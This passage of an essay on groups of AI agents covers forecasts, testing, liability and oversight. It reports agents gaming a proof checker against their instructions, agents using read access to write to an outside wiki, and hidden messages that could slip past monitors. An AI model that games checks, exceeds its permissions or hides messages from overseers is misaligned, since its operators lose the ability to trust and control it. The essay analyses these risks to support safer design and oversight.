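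These groups appeared ten months or more after the predicted start of the second phase, and they were much smaller than millions of agents. Moltbook had millions of members, but they hardly cooperated. The groups also didn't spread like algae. They used computers that OpenAI controlled, and activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after the company found out about it.

The forecast also predicted that models kept inside companies would fall behind groups that roamed the internet, because only the free groups would learn to deal with other AI systems. So far the opposite has happened. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and the company's staff chose the problem, formed the groups and passed ideas between them. This arrangement looks much more like the forecast's first phase, on a huge scale, than its second.

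Groups of AI models have become more capable as their members have improved. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, for example, groups of four chose far better with a stronger model. The forecast's most important mistake was the assumption that people already had the models they needed, and that organising them properly would matter more than improving them.

It will be hard to tell whether the fourth phase has begun, even when its predicted date arrives. The phase starts when the combined "effective intelligence" of all AI exceeds that of humanity, but no benchmark will show this, according to the forecast. One reader objected that nobody can measure effective intelligence and suggested using influence over the future instead. That is closer to what people care about but not much easier to measure.

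### Whether to test models or groups

Anyone who thinks a hive mind can come only after superintelligence has little reason to test groups of models now. On the other three views, testing individual models is not enough. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that safety will also depend on agents' shared surroundings.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that agents in a group can behave in ways that a test of one agent would miss. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 100 agents running on Google's Gemini tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the software that checked the proofs. Genewein and colleagues explain that the bug let an agent replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated although their instructions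 forbade it. About a quarter reported the cheating. Some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

Someone testing a single Gemini agent might have seen a cheat, a whistleblower or neither. The speed at which the trick spread and the response to it were both properties of the group. The researchers who ran the experiment think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help.

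Developers cannot test every possible group of agents, because 100 different agents can form 3,921,225 groups of four. It is more practical to test the groups people intend to use and monitor the rest as they form.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would separate the market from the open internet and real financial systems. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check payments, programs and messages before they affected the real world.

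This is sensible for risky work, but human approval would remove much of the speed that makes agents worth using, so companies would have a strong reason to skip it. It is also hard to keep agents apart from the internet, as the German wiki shows, because those agents used their permission to read as a way to write. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that several layers of protection help only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

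### Who answers for a group

When many agents contribute to an accident, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one agent or person. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", and List speaks of a "responsibility gap". He compares it with an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame.

Company law already fills some of these gaps. If no employee or director is individually liable for a polluted river, a court can still make the company pay. A well-organised group of AI agents might be a group agent in List's sense, unlike a crowd moving through a square. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of AI agents may have none, which would make it hard to penalise. The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose would solve this by giving AI managers property that a court could take.

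Neely, a consultant on technology and governance, argues that if a group's abilities come from how somebody connected the agents, whoever owns those connections should answer for what the group does. He asks whether a company can name one executive responsible for the whole system, including the parts it bought from others.

His rule works well for groups like those OpenAI ran, because one company built the system, supplied the computers and could switch them off. It would also stop a company from blaming a model's supplier for a fault in the company's own arrangement. But it fails for a patchwork that forms in an open market, where nobody owns all the connections. In that case, a regulator could hold each owner responsible for its own agents and require insurance against harm that nobody can trace.

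Evans and colleagues would rely more on institutions. They compare the usual way of training models, in which people reward good answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this method can work for billions of agents. They want agents to have defined roles with rules attached. A court can function because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury carry the same duties whoever fills them. A government's AI might, for example, check a company's hiring software for discrimination. Roles help divide power, but they don't settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. Neely accepts that anyone may fill a role, but he wants a named person to own the system that fills it.

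### Whether messages make a group easier to inspect

The superorganism forecast assumed that large groups would be nearly impossible to keep in line with human aims, partly because their members would stop using language people could follow. A reader replied that groups might be easier to control than a single agent, since people can read the messages between members and design the structure the members work in.

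The reader has a point, because members of a group have to tell each other what they are doing, while a single mind can keep its plans to itself. The agents on the German wiki wrote in words people could read, so outside researchers could work out how they had cheated. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue similarly that the written reasoning of individual models should stay readable so that people can check it for deception.

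However, other AI systems would have to read the messages. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million of them, which would take one person 7,500 hours to read at ten seconds each, or almost four years of full-time work. An AI monitor could read them much faster, but if it runs on the same model as the agents, it might miss the same things they do.

Readable messages can also be misleading. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that training agents to communicate better could lead them to hide messages in plain English. For example, two agents might come to use "quickly" for one plan and "soon" for another, and a monitor would see only an ordinary sentence. Agents that exchange internal states instead of text would produce no messages a person could read.

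People can inspect only the channels they know about. Nobody had expected the agents to use a German wiki, and their 18,000 posts there were useless as a warning until somebody found them. A group is therefore easier to inspect than a single mind of equal ability only if its members have to communicate in ordinary language and its operators control every channel the members can use. Developers can build groups that way, though the groups would be somewhat slower.
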